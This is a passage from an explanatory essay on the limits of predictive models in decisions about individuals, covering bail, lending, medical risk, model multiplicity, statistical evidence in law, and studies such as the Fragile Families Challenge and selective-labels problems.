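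Wang and colleagues point out that this would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have lived, or nearly four for every futile operation avoided. It also treats patients with the same risk as if they would all gain equally from surgery and feel the same about taking the chance. Their objection is weaker if doctors reconsider only the riskiest 1 percent. Even here, the forecast is only part of the decision, because someone still has to choose how many wrongly delayed patients are acceptable.

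Bail raises the same question more sharply. The New York study suggests that a model could choose better than judges whom to jail, but not that anyone's risk is high enough to justify jail. Narayanan describes a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. From the answers, they concluded that even short stays do grave harm and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain. In the threshold formula H/(B + H), this means that the harm of wrongly jailing someone (H) is so large compared with the benefit of preventing a crime (B) that no realistic score reaches the threshold. Other surveys or methods could give a different answer, but better prediction alone can't determine whether a person's risk justifies jail.

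Critics and builders now agree on much of this. In a 2025 paper, Liu and 34 colleagues, including Simone Zhang and all four people who wrote "Against Predictive Optimization", agree that organisations should judge a model by what happens to people after its introduction, and that accuracy on old data is not enough. Two education programmes show why. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out seems to have had little or no effect.

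Liu and colleagues also agree that prediction can be enough when the available help works for nearly everyone at risk. In Los Angeles, researchers have used public-service records to predict who will become homeless, so that the county can offer them money beforehand. If the money reliably prevents homelessness, differences in how much it helps each person matter little. An agency may also have moral reasons to help the worst-off first, even if others would gain more. Liu and colleagues ask only that the agency say so openly instead of presenting this as the efficient choice.

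They even expect automation to do better when the human has no information that the model lacks and nothing else requires a human to decide. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do before there is good evidence. "Against Predictive Optimization" would keep a model out of use until its developer had justified it, while someone more concerned about the failings of judges and caseworkers might run a trial immediately.

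### Deciding without ranking people

Anyone who rejects a predictive model has to replace it with something. Wang and colleagues admire the categories that American states used to ration COVID-19 vaccines. Older people came early because age strongly predicts the risk of death, and health workers came first partly in recognition of the danger they had faced. People could understand the rules, argue about them and work out roughly when their turn would come. But the categories were crude. According to one study that Narayanan cites, vaccinating the most socially active people first would have saved far more lives, although it would also have rewarded people for going out during a pandemic.

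Partial lotteries suit decisions in which many people qualify and nobody can tell who would do best. A university could set a minimum standard and draw names from everyone who met it. This avoids the false precision of ranking applicants by tiny differences in predicted grades, and it gives no one a reason to polish an application beyond the minimum. But it ignores whatever the ranking did predict, and the university still has to choose the minimum. Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit bail decisions, because people expect a court to treat similar defendants alike.

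An organisation can sometimes help everyone, or whole groups, without predicting which individuals need help. A court can send reminders to all its defendants, not just those likely to forget. In Wisconsin, information about schools and districts was as useful for directing help as individual risk scores, so the state could support the schools where many pupils drop out without scoring each pupil. Struggling pupils in successful schools would then get less help.

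Expanding help and buying a model both cost money. Suppose an agency has $100,000, helping each family costs $1,000, and 20 percent of families would benefit. If it picks 100 families at random, about 20 benefit. A model might raise the share who benefit to 30 percent. If the model costs $40,000, the agency can help only 60 families, of whom 18 benefit. If it costs $10,000, the agency can help 90, of whom 27 benefit. In this example, the model is worth buying only if it costs less than a third of the budget. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than targeting it better.

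That option isn't always available. Cancelling a software contract doesn't give a hospital more donor kidneys, and a judge must still decide what to do with each defendant. A court could stop jailing people for predicted risk altogether, but it would then have to accept any crimes and missed hearings that reminders and other support didn't prevent.

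## What a probability says about one person

Suppose a model gives a defendant a 30 percent risk of a new arrest. Someone who thinks a human must decide may object that the number describes past defendants with similar records, not this defendant. A supporter of statistical rules will answer that every prediction, including the judge's, describes other people in this way. To choose between these views, we need to know what a probability for a single person could mean.

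### One defendant, four rates

A hypothetical court has records of 1,000 released defendants. The person now before the judge is 22, has a full-time job and faces a shoplifting charge.

| Group in the records | People | New arrests | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone released | 1,000 | 300 | 30 percent |
| Under 25 | 200 | 90 | 45 percent |
| Full-time job | 400 | 60 | 15 percent |
| Under 25, full-time job, shoplifting charge | 3 | 1 | 33 percent |

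The defendant belongs to all four groups, and every rate is correct. The members of the narrowest group are most like the defendant, but there are only three of them. If one had behaved differently, the rate would have been 0 or 67 percent instead of 33. If the court also matched people by street and school, the group would contain only the defendant, whose outcome hasn't happened yet, so there would be no rate to calculate.

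A person's probability can change with the group whose rate you use. Philosophers call that group the reference class, and they call this difficulty the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it arise even for accounts that don't define probability as a frequency, including the account on which a probability is someone's degree of belief, though many philosophers think only frequency accounts face it. The problem is a poor argument for preferring judges to models, because a judge who ignores the table and relies on experience still has to decide whether this defendant is more like the young people or the employed people who have come through the court.

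Models don't solve the reference class problem either. Roth and Tolbert point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (2025) that training a model amounts to finding the groups automatically. The model will give the 22-year-old a single number, but a model with different assumptions about how age and employment combine would give a different one.

### Is there a true risk?

In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid finds little reason to believe that the rate would settle at the defendant's real risk as the court added more facts. He calls this idea "deep" risk. Nobody has shown that the rates do settle, and it would be hard to check because the matching group shrinks with every new fact. Even a coin toss might become perfectly predictable with enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, and its deep probability would then be 0 or 1.

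Dawid therefore also tries starting from the forecasts instead of the groups. Suppose a forecaster gives every defendant a probability using only certain recorded facts. We can compare these forecasts with what happened, though not with the defendants' true risks. The basic test is calibration. A stricter test requires the forecasts to match the outcomes on average in every subgroup that the same facts can define, such as employed people under 25. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same facts and both pass all such tests, their forecasts must converge as the number of cases grows without limit.

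This result is surprising because the tests involve only groups, yet they almost determine the numbers for individuals. But it holds only in the long run, so a forecaster could change the number for any one defendant and still pass. Also, no method can guarantee a pass whatever the outcomes are.

The numbers also depend on which facts the forecasters use. If they learn who has a job, a group of people who each had a 30 percent forecast might split into equal halves with forecasts of 15 and 45 percent. The 30 percent forecast would still be valid for a forecaster who didn't know who had a job. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist, though it can still be useful to make forecasts about individuals. For a prisoner up for parole, Dawid would use everything known about the prisoner to work out the odds at which to bet on a violent act. Other people would have reason to trust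 that forecast if Dawid's earlier ones had matched the outcomes.

A 30 percent score is about this defendant only in a limited sense. It is the rate of new arrests among people with the same recorded facts, and it applies to the defendant as long as we know nothing else that matters. We can't tell from the score whether each of 100 such people might or might not have been arrested again, or whether 30 were always going to be and 70 never were, and the court's records would look the same in both cases.

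### Two equally accurate models

Suppose a court is choosing between two models that agree about 800 of 1,000 defendants. For another 100 people, group A, the first model gives a risk of 20 percent and the second gives 60 percent. For the remaining 100, group B, these figures are reversed. In each group, 40 people are later arrested again. The two models are equally accurate on any measure that covers all 1,000 defendants. But with a detention threshold of 25 percent, everyone in group A would be released under the first model and detained under the second.

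Equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person, which researchers call model multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who described it as a "crisis of justifiability". If a lender's model rejects someone whom an equally accurate model would have approved, the applicant can reasonably ask why the lender used that one.

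Disagreements like this occur in practice. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models differed in their design, in how much data they learned from, and in how and where the data were collected. Using more training data greatly reduced the variation in a patient's estimated risk that was due to the amount of data. The variation due to model design and data collection remained large, even among models that did well overall. A study of hospitalised covid-19 patients in Brazil, *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, also found that models with similar overall accuracy gave substantially different estimates for individual patients.

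Equally good models can still agree about most people, even when there are many such models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that the number of equally good models matters less than how far their predictions overlap.

The court in the example can also resolve the disagreement by looking at group A, where one model predicted 20 new arrests and the other 60. There were 40, so both models were wrong about the group by 20 percentage points. If the court changes both predictions to 40 percent and does the same for group B, the models agree. They are also more accurate. The usual measure is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting a new arrest as 1 and no new arrest as 0. For these 200 people, it falls from 0.28 to 0.24.

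Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that if two models disagree about enough people, past cases can always be used to correct at least one of them. Their method takes everyone about whom the models differ by more than, say, 5 percentage points and splits them into two groups according to which model gives the higher risk. The larger group contains at least half of these people. Within it, the models' average predictions are more than 5 points apart, so the actual rate can't be within 2.5 points of both. Past cases will therefore show that at least one model is wrong about the group, and correcting that model reduces its error. The process is then repeated. It can't go on forever, because the error can't fall below zero, and it stops only when the models nearly agree about nearly everyone.

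A large agency can manage the amount of data required. In Roth and Tolbert's worked example, each model starts with an average squared error of at most 0.1. Making the models agree within 5 points for 95 percent of people takes at most 800 rounds and about 34,000 records. The number of records is approximate because the formula leaves out constant factors, but it doesn't grow with the number of facts recorded about each person. Allegheny County had nearly 77,000 referrals for its first model, but many local courts have far fewer cases.

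When an organisation finds a large disagreement between two good models, it should check which one is wrong about the people they disagree on before choosing between them. Model multiplicity persists partly because developers usually choose the best model of a particular type, and a model that corrects these errors may not be of that type.

### What remains open for one person

The procedure guarantees that two models will agree, but not that they will be right. Both could give 40 percent to a group in which some members would have had 15 percent on fuller information. The procedure also works only if everyone accepts the same data as representative of the people the models will score. It can't settle a dispute between two hospitals that measure tumours differently. If a court jails high-risk defendants, there is no record of what they would have done if released, so their predictions can't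 be checked against outcomes.

Two models that agree within 5 points may still lead to different decisions about the same person. If one gives a defendant a probability of 24 percent and the other gives 26, only the second exceeds a threshold of 25 percent. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) mentions an extension by Du and colleagues that also makes the models agree on which action is best for each person.

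Some people will still get conflicting scores. Roth and colleagues imagine one of them, Kasey, in the last 1 percent of people about whom the models disagree. The models' agreement about everyone else doesn't help Kasey, and the researchers admit that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever score is better for the person. An agency with 10,000 cases could do this for the 100 people in that 1 percent, though probably not for 4,000.

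To do either, the agency has to know who these people are. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes measuring how much the predictions of equally accurate models differ for each person. A judge who saw "30 percent, but similar models range from 20 to 60" would have a better idea of how much weight to give the score. A narrow range wouldn't prove that the score was right, since models trained on the same incomplete records may make the same mistake.

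### The gatecrashers

Lawyers had a version of this puzzle long before machine learning was used to set bail. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 10 of them bought tickets. The organiser sues John, who was in the crowd, and has no other evidence against him. The probability that John sneaked in is 99 percent. In a civil case the organiser normally has to show only that its claim is more likely true than false, so John should apparently lose. Yet most people who consider the case think it would be wrong to hold him liable. If this evidence were enough, the organiser could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the 10 who paid.

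The 99 percent also depends on the reference class. Roth and Tolbert discuss a variant by the philosopher Renée Bolinger in which another spectator, Alfred, is a Canadian former boy scout. Of the 10 scouts present, 9 paid, and of the 3 Canadians, 2 paid. The chance that Alfred sneaked in is therefore 99, 10 or 33 percent, depending on whether he is counted as a spectator, a scout or a Canadian. Taken literally, the figures together imply that he paid, which a court that picked one of the three rates would have missed. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make 11 people who paid, but only 10 did, so at least one of them was both. Alfred is the only Canadian scout there, so he must have paid.

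The risk of error, which people often give as their reason for not relying on statistics, also applies to witnesses. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a bus that causes an accident. In one version, a witness who is right 70 percent of the time identifies it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In another, there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts will typically accept the witness's evidence but refuse to find the company liable on its market share alone, although the probability is the same.

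They explain the difference by asking what would have happened if the bus had belonged to someone else. The witness would probably not have named the Blue Bus Company, but the company's market share would have been the same. They therefore call the testimony sensitive to the truth, unlike the market share. The ticket count at the rodeo isn't sensitive either, since it would be equally strong evidence against John if he were one of the 10 who had paid. DNA evidence also involves statistics, but it is usually sensitive, because an innocent person's DNA probably would not have been at the scene.

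That explains the intuition, but not why a court should follow it. Refusing good statistical evidence means making more mistakes. Enoch and colleagues ask which of two criminal justice systems you would want your children to live under. In the first, courts convict only people they know to be guilty, in the philosopher's demanding sense of "know". In the second, courts don't require such knowledge but convict fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, and regard a preference for the first as a fetish for knowledge.

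Enoch and colleagues distrust the statistics because of incentives. If John knows that a court will hold him liable because of what the rest of the crowd did, buying a ticket costs him money and gives him no protection. The law deters people best when breaking it makes punishment much more likely. This argument is more persuasive than the appeal to knowledge, but it doesn't cover every case. A bus company's incentives are more complicated, and Enoch and colleagues accept that the argument may sometimes be too weak to justify the loss of accuracy. Michael Pardo instead thinks safety should matter in law, which roughly means that the court could not easily have been wrong. *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre, 2019) is a reply to him.

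Like the ticket count, a risk score based on age and past convictions is the same whether or not the defendant is going to commit another crime. Counting past convictions at least gives people a reason to avoid them, but nobody can choose their age. A one-way ticket abroad is better evidence of what a particular defendant plans to do, because someone who meant to come to court would probably not have bought it. The EU's ban on predicting crime solely from a profile makes a similar distinction, since it exempts tools that support an assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

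But a bail decision, unlike a guilty verdict, doesn't require the judge to declare that the defendant has done anything, and it concerns future crimes, which nobody can have witnessed. The gatecrasher case therefore shows that a high probability can be too little for a finding of guilt, but not that a court may never act on one.

### Treating someone as an individual

John might complain that the court judged him by the crowd he was in. But it would be absurd to address this with a rule against generalising about groups. A doctor prescribes a drug because it helped most patients with the same illness, and the patient has no reason to feel wronged.

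Eidelson (2013) argues in *Treating People as Individuals* that treating people as individuals is compatible with generalising about them, but requires respecting them as autonomous, meaning able to shape their own lives. On this account, a lender could use repayment statistics, but it would have trouble justifying a refusal based on the tendency of an applicant's neighbours to default if it ignored the applicant's own ten years of paid bills.

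Frederick Schauer, who defends generalisation in law, thinks the contrast between group evidence and individual evidence is much weaker than it looks. We trust the witness to the bus accident because people in similar conditions usually identify buses correctly. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen also denies that statistical discrimination is wrong in itself, and thinks you treat someone as an individual if you use all the relevant information you can reasonably get, including statistics. This makes the demand to treat people as individuals much easier to apply, and means that a model with 800 facts about a family might treat it more individually than a caseworker who remembers five.

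More facts about a person don't solve every problem with a prediction, however. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that a decision-maker who relies on a prediction based on former students partly holds an applicant responsible for how those students did. Extra detail makes the comparison group more like the applicant, but its members are still other people. Extra detail can also make a prediction less certain by leaving fewer similar cases to learn from, as in the group of three defendants. Some uncertainty also comes from events that haven't happened yet, such as whether the student gets a tutor or takes a part-time job.

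Cen and Raghavan propose a legal right to be an exception, which would bar a decision-maker from assuming that a rule fits a particular person just because it is accurate on average. The decision-maker would have to consider how much harm the decision could do, how much information about the person the rule uses, and how uncertain its prediction is. The greater the harm, the more confident they would have to be that the person is not an exception. At the extreme, no prediction made at birth could justify locking up a baby for life.

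Cen and Raghavan model their approach on American death penalty law. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. Cen and Raghavan would accept a cursory check when little is at stake.

People could invoke the right without proving that the rule had made a mistake. A jailed defendant can't show that they would have come to court, but they can show that the court jailed them without considering how uncertain the score was. The right concerns how a court decides, so a careful court could make a mistake without violating it, and a court that tossed a coin would violate it even if the result was correct. To contest a decision, someone would first show that the decision-maker had neglected one of the three considerations. The decision-maker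 could answer that doing better would have been too costly or would have harmed others, and the person could then propose a workable alternative.

Part of this already follows from choosing a threshold properly, since the threshold rises with the harm of acting wrongly. The right adds a duty to examine the score itself, so that a 30 percent estimate from three similar people counts for less than one from 3,000. It would also put the burden on the institution. In the Loomis case, the court reasoned that Loomis could have denied or explained the information in the COMPAS report, but that was little help because he couldn't see how the model weighed it.

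Cen and Raghavan also worry about scale. An applicant whom one recruiter underrates may impress another, but if many employers use the same model, they may all reject that applicant. This is a strong argument for giving people the model misjudges some way around its verdict, even if it makes fewer mistakes in total than the recruiters.

The proposal doesn't specify how much certainty is enough, and it leaves the measurement of harm to other work. A court that applied it very strictly could never jail someone on a 30 percent score, because the court would know that most people with that score were exceptions. Supporters might welcome that result, but a judge who thinks the crimes prevented justify jailing the exceptions too would disagree, and the right alone can't resolve that disagreement.

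### Accusing people and helping them

These arguments are strongest when an institution punishes or accuses someone. When a court convicts someone, it declares that they did something, so the conviction is a serious wrong if the only evidence would have been the same had they been innocent. Stopping someone's benefits for suspected fraud is similar, and so is investigating them for child abuse. But an agency can reasonably open a child-abuse investigation on much weaker evidence than a court needs, because the purpose of the investigation is to find better evidence.

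Offering help doesn't require such a declaration. If a court sends reminders to 100 people with a 30 percent risk of missing a hearing, the 70 who would have come anyway get a message they didn't need, but the court hasn't blamed them for what other people did. Enoch and colleagues likewise think that some decisions about allocating resources raise no suspicion about statistical evidence.

Ordering a queue is also easier to defend. If a hospital has nurses for 50 home visits and 200 patients who want one, some patients must wait whatever method it uses. Ranking them by their estimated risk of readmission doesn't imply that anyone has done wrong, and a patient near the bottom can't demand certainty that everyone above is sicker. The hospital should still reconcile its models if they produce very different lists, and check that the visits help the patients at the top. A queue can still do serious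 harm if the people at the back never get anything, as can happen with donor organs.

Bail and lending are harder to classify. Detention before trial isn't officially a punishment, but the defendant is still jailed. Refusing someone a loan isn't an accusation, but they may lose a house as a result. In such cases, the objections to judging people by groups should count for more as the person stands to lose more and has less chance to answer.

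### What evidence could settle

A single outcome can't show whether a score was right. If one model gives a defendant a 20 percent chance of a new arrest and another gives 60 percent, an arrest is some evidence for the second model, under which it was three times as likely, but it is consistent with both. Showing that one of the models is wrong requires outcomes for many similar defendants, and even then the result is about the group rather than any one defendant.

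Data also cannot determine whether 99 percent is enough to hold John liable, or whether a defendant deserves the benefit of the doubt when two good models conflict. Two people who agree on every number in the file can still answer differently if one thinks courts should simply make as few mistakes as possible and the other thinks punishment requires evidence about what this person did.

An agency can count how many people get conflicting scores from equally accurate models, and correct the models when the disagreement affects enough of them. It can test whether people behave differently when their own conduct has little effect on their score. It can find out whether additional facts divide people scored at 30 percent risk into groups with clearly different outcomes. If knowing about a job separates people with a 15 percent risk from people with a 45 percent risk, a decision-maker who can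 learn about the job has good reason not to treat them all alike.

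## What a model cannot observe about a person

A judge can ask a defendant whether they have a job, but a model can use that fact only if somebody recorded it for this defendant and for the thousands of earlier ones whose cases the model learned from. Many relevant facts are never recorded, and some don't exist yet when the court decides.

In his 1954 book, Meehl, a psychologist who compared formulas with experts, gave the best-known example of a fact missing from a model. A formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are rare. Meehl generally favoured formulas but accepted this exception. It is much harder to say how many of the things a judge or caseworker notices also justify overriding a prediction.

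### Two sources of error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide a model's error into two parts. As before, X stands for a person's recorded features and Y for the outcome, and f(X) is the model's prediction. E(Y | X) is the true average outcome among people with the same features. Then

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²].

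The left side is the expected squared error of the predictions. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among people with identical recorded features. The second is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people.

Suppose 30 percent of a group of similar defendants will be arrested again, but the model gives them all a score of 40 percent. The irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the learning error is (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. A better algorithm or more past cases could correct the score to 30 percent, which would remove the learning error but leave the irreducible error at 0.21.

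The name "irreducible" is a little misleading, because recording another fact can reduce this part of the error. If the court starts to record jobs and the group splits into the halves described earlier, with risks of 15 and 45 percent, the irreducible error falls from 0.21 to about 0.19. The improvement is small even though one half of the group is three times as risky as the other.

Extra facts also make learning harder, as with the group of only three similar defendants. Lundberg and colleagues give the example of a fairly simple model with 1,000 features and an interaction between every pair of them, which has 500,500 numbers to estimate. People who say that a model needs "more data" may therefore mean more facts about each person or more people, and these have different effects.

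| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More past cases | Unchanged | Falls |
| A better algorithm | Unchanged | Falls |
| More facts about each person | Falls or stays the same | May rise |

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge, which published its results in 2020, tested how well researchers could predict people's lives from unusually rich data. The data came from a study of thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Hundreds of researchers received 12,942 features covering the years from birth to age nine, including family income and teachers' reports. They used 2,121 training cases to build models that predicted six outcomes at age 15, and the organisers tested the models on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

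For school grades, the best model had an R² of 0.19 on the families held out for testing. R² is the proportion by which a model reduces squared error compared with predicting the average grade for everyone, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect predictions. At 0.19, the squared error is 19 percent lower, but the typical error, its square root, is only 10 percent lower. The best models also did only modestly better than a regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

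The contest couldn't show how much of the remaining error was irreducible. The data had six times as many features as training cases, so the models probably had a good deal of learning error too.

### What the interviewers found

Lundberg and colleagues held 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families. They mostly chose children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, and added some for whom the prediction was about right. The main interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction, which made it harder to steer the conversation towards an explanation that fit them.

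The data ended when the children were nine, and some children's grades depended on later events. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for Charles, on a scale from 1 to 4. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could supervise him. In the term the survey covered, he worked in the basement, often played video games, and got 1.75. His grades recovered after his mother ended this arrangement. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of high school.

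Other facts existed early enough for the model to use, but nobody recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.04 for Lola, and her actual average was 3.75.

A survey can record a fact too coarsely, as Hennessey's case shows. At nine, she was asked how close she felt to her mother and chose the lowest of four options, "not very close". Her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. A child whose mother was merely distant could have given the same answer, so the model could not distinguish the two. It predicted 2.71 for Hennessey, who got 1.25.

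The researchers did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. A neighbour mattered to Lola, and another child benefited from a landlord who built a gym in the basement. No standard form could ask about every influence like these, but a person who asked open questions might well hear about them.

These stories are plausible, but people can usually find a cause for something once they know it happened. The interviews don't show whether children with helpful neighbours generally do better at school, or how much of the model's error came from such facts. In *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course*, Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues (2026) find some support in other research for the idea that unexpected events are a likely cause of unpredictability.

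A human reviewer could have found only some of what the model missed. A caseworker who visited Lola at nine might have met the neighbour, and one who talked to Hennessey might have learned how bad things were at home. But nobody could have told from a visit that Bella's father would die. A reviewer can find out what has happened since a file was last updated, but not what will happen after the decision. Errors caused by later events are therefore not a reason for human review.

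### Larger registers and language models

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) later used the same American data to test many more outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, they predicted 484 outcomes at age 15 and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain in R² over a model that used a single feature was only 0.01. For 31 percent of the outcomes, the model they selected did no better than predicting the average.

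A few outcomes were much more predictable, with an R² of 0.53 for household income and 0.63 for whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other biological parent. Both tend to change slowly, so knowing them at age nine helps a great deal in predicting them later. Credit scoring may benefit in the same way if people who have paid their bills for years mostly keep paying them.

The study predicted six years ahead, whereas public agencies often predict weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. Its models also had few cases to learn from. On the other hand, they didn't have to account for changes over time, because all the children were born within a few years of one another. An agency's model learns from old cases and then scores new people, for whom the old patterns may no longer hold.

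*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Dutch contest where 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The researchers trained some models on government registers covering about four million people, and others on a survey with known outcomes for only 987 people in the training data.

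| Best model | People who had a child whom the model identified | Predicted births that happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registers | 64 percent | 55 percent |
| Survey | 66 percent | 91 percent |

The survey model had a somewhat easier test, because births were more common among the people in the survey. But it also made smaller errors when the researchers compared both models on the same people. More cases would probably not have helped the register model much, since it improved only marginally beyond about 100,000.

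The survey's great advantage was that it asked people whether and when they intended to have children. Only 38 percent of the survey models outperformed a simple model that used only the answer to that question. This gives some support to the view that officials should talk to people before deciding about them. The finding may not apply as well to bail decisions, because a defendant who plans to flee has a strong reason to lie about it.

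Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the error came from chance. They simulated a population in which conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were partly random. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the two percentages in the table and has a maximum of 1. A model given each person's age, partnership and intentions scored only 0.86 to 0.94 in the simulated survey, depending on how often contraception failed. The best model in the real survey scored 0.76, so these kinds of chance explain only part of its error. The rest could come from missing facts, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance.

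The contest included a language model trained on life histories written out as text. It scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below the winner, which scored 0.59 using an established method based on decision trees. But the contest ended in October 2024, and language models have improved greatly since then.

More recent work with a language model has produced better results. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 65,000 life histories from a long-running German survey. They gave it part of a person's history and had it predict the next event, such as a marriage or a new job, and the person's age at the time. It predicted the right kind of event in 61.6 percent of cases, compared with 58.2 percent for the best older method. It got both the event and the age right in 35.3 percent of cases, compared with 15.0 percent.

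Predictions of when events happen have improved a lot, but some of these events are easy to predict. The end of military service, for example, almost always follows the start. A lender instead needs to know whether one particular event, a default, will happen at all. The limits on predicting which events happen have therefore eased much less than the limits on predicting when.

Given the same facts about each person, even the strongest algorithm can remove only learning error. Language models might do more by drawing additional facts from caseworkers' notes and letters, which older methods could hardly use, but none of these studies tested that.

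Real differences between groups can also be nearly useless for making predictions about individuals. Breen and Seltzer, in *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, used census records to predict the age at death of 121,000 American men born in 1910. Among men who reached 65, college graduates lived almost three years longer than those with only elementary schooling. Yet the best model explained 1.3 percent of the variation, because in both groups some men died in their late 60s and others lived past 95. A pension fund with thousands of members could make good use of the three-year difference, but it barely helps predict when any one member will die.

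### Outcomes that nobody observed

Some gaps in the data come from the decisions a model is supposed to improve. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, an employer sees the work only of people it hires, and a court sees new arrests only among defendants it releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student while consulting for a company that made very small loans. If a loan officer had approved someone the model would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the officer or the model was right. If the officer had refused someone the model would have approved, there was no loan and therefore no repayment record.

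Suppose loan officers consider 1,000 applicants and approve 700, of whom 70 default. A model would also approve 700, but only 600 of them are people the officers approved, and 30 of those defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 100 would have defaulted, because the officers rejected them. The model's total could be from 30 to 130 defaults, so the lender can't tell whether it would do better than the officers' 70.

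The lender might assume that the 100 would default at the same 5 percent rate as the 600, for a total of 35 defaults under the model. But the officers may have refused them after noticing something the records leave out. If 60 of them would have defaulted, the total would be 90. If the officers were merely prejudiced, the lower figure could be about right. The New York bail estimate has the same problem with the defendants whom judges jailed.

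Applicants also influence whose outcomes a lender sees. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that applicants probably use private information when deciding whether to accept a loan on the terms offered. Someone who expects to lose a job may accept terms that a more secure applicant would turn down, and the lender's data will then overrepresent people who expect to lose their jobs.

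Statisticians can often calculate a range for the model's performance. The method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a range if the judge may have seen unrecorded facts, and gives a single figure only under further assumptions, chiefly that the recorded facts explain whom the judge released.

D'Amour explains an experimental method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which randomly chosen officers see the model's advice and the others don't. The lender can then measure which group makes better decisions without guessing about the applicants they refused. It can still estimate only a range for how well the model would decide alone, but the experiment narrows that range.

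### When the target is arrest

All of this assumes that the model predicts what the organisation cares about. If a court wants to prevent crime but trains its model on arrests, adding facts about each person can make the predictions of crime worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove this mathematically in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, using neighbourhoods as their main example.

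Suppose Ray and Tom were each arrested three times last year for selling drugs. The police make an arrest for one sale in five where Ray lives and for one in 20 where Tom lives, so Ray made about 15 sales and Tom about 60. Next year Ray makes 20 sales and Tom makes 50, both a little closer to the average. Ray can then expect four arrests and Tom two or three.

A model that includes the neighbourhood will give Ray the higher score. He is more likely to be arrested, but the score is wrong as a measure of crime because Tom sells far more drugs. A model that uses only past arrests will give them equal scores, which is still wrong about crime, but less so. Adding the neighbourhood lowers the irreducible error in predicting arrests, so a developer who tests the model only on arrests will think it has improved.

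Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude that developers should leave out a feature if it goes up with the target but down with the true outcome, or the reverse, among people who are otherwise alike. The rule is sound but hard to apply when nobody has recorded the true outcome. The researchers had real data on 25,918 felony arrests but had to simulate the crimes. The same problem arises in child protection, where some harm is never reported.

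Wang and colleagues imagine a state that replaces the minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents are rare, so the developers train the model to predict speeding violations instead. The records contain no drivers under 16, so the model has no data on the age group the policy would newly allow to drive. A careful examiner might notice that a 15-year-old panics at junctions, but would also have no record of how such drivers turn out.

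The best remedy is to record the outcome that matters and train the model on it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on the true outcome made predictions more accurate and reduced racial disparities. Hospitals can sometimes do this because their files may show how ill a patient is as well as how much the treatment cost, but a court can't record crimes that nobody reports.

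### Records that are old, wrong or off limits

The records a model uses can be out of date. For example, a court's database may still list a charge as pending a week after prosecutors dropped it. A points table that counts pending charges will then give the defendant too high a score, and a more accurate algorithm using the same data would repeat the mistake. A defence lawyer can easily correct the error if someone at the hearing has the authority to act on the correction.

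Collecting facts also costs money. The American study behind the Fragile Families data sent interviewers to observe only some of the families at home, because its budget didn't cover them all. A judge can start asking defendants about their family circumstances tomorrow, but a court that wanted its model to use them would have to interview every defendant in the same way for years before it had enough cases to train it.

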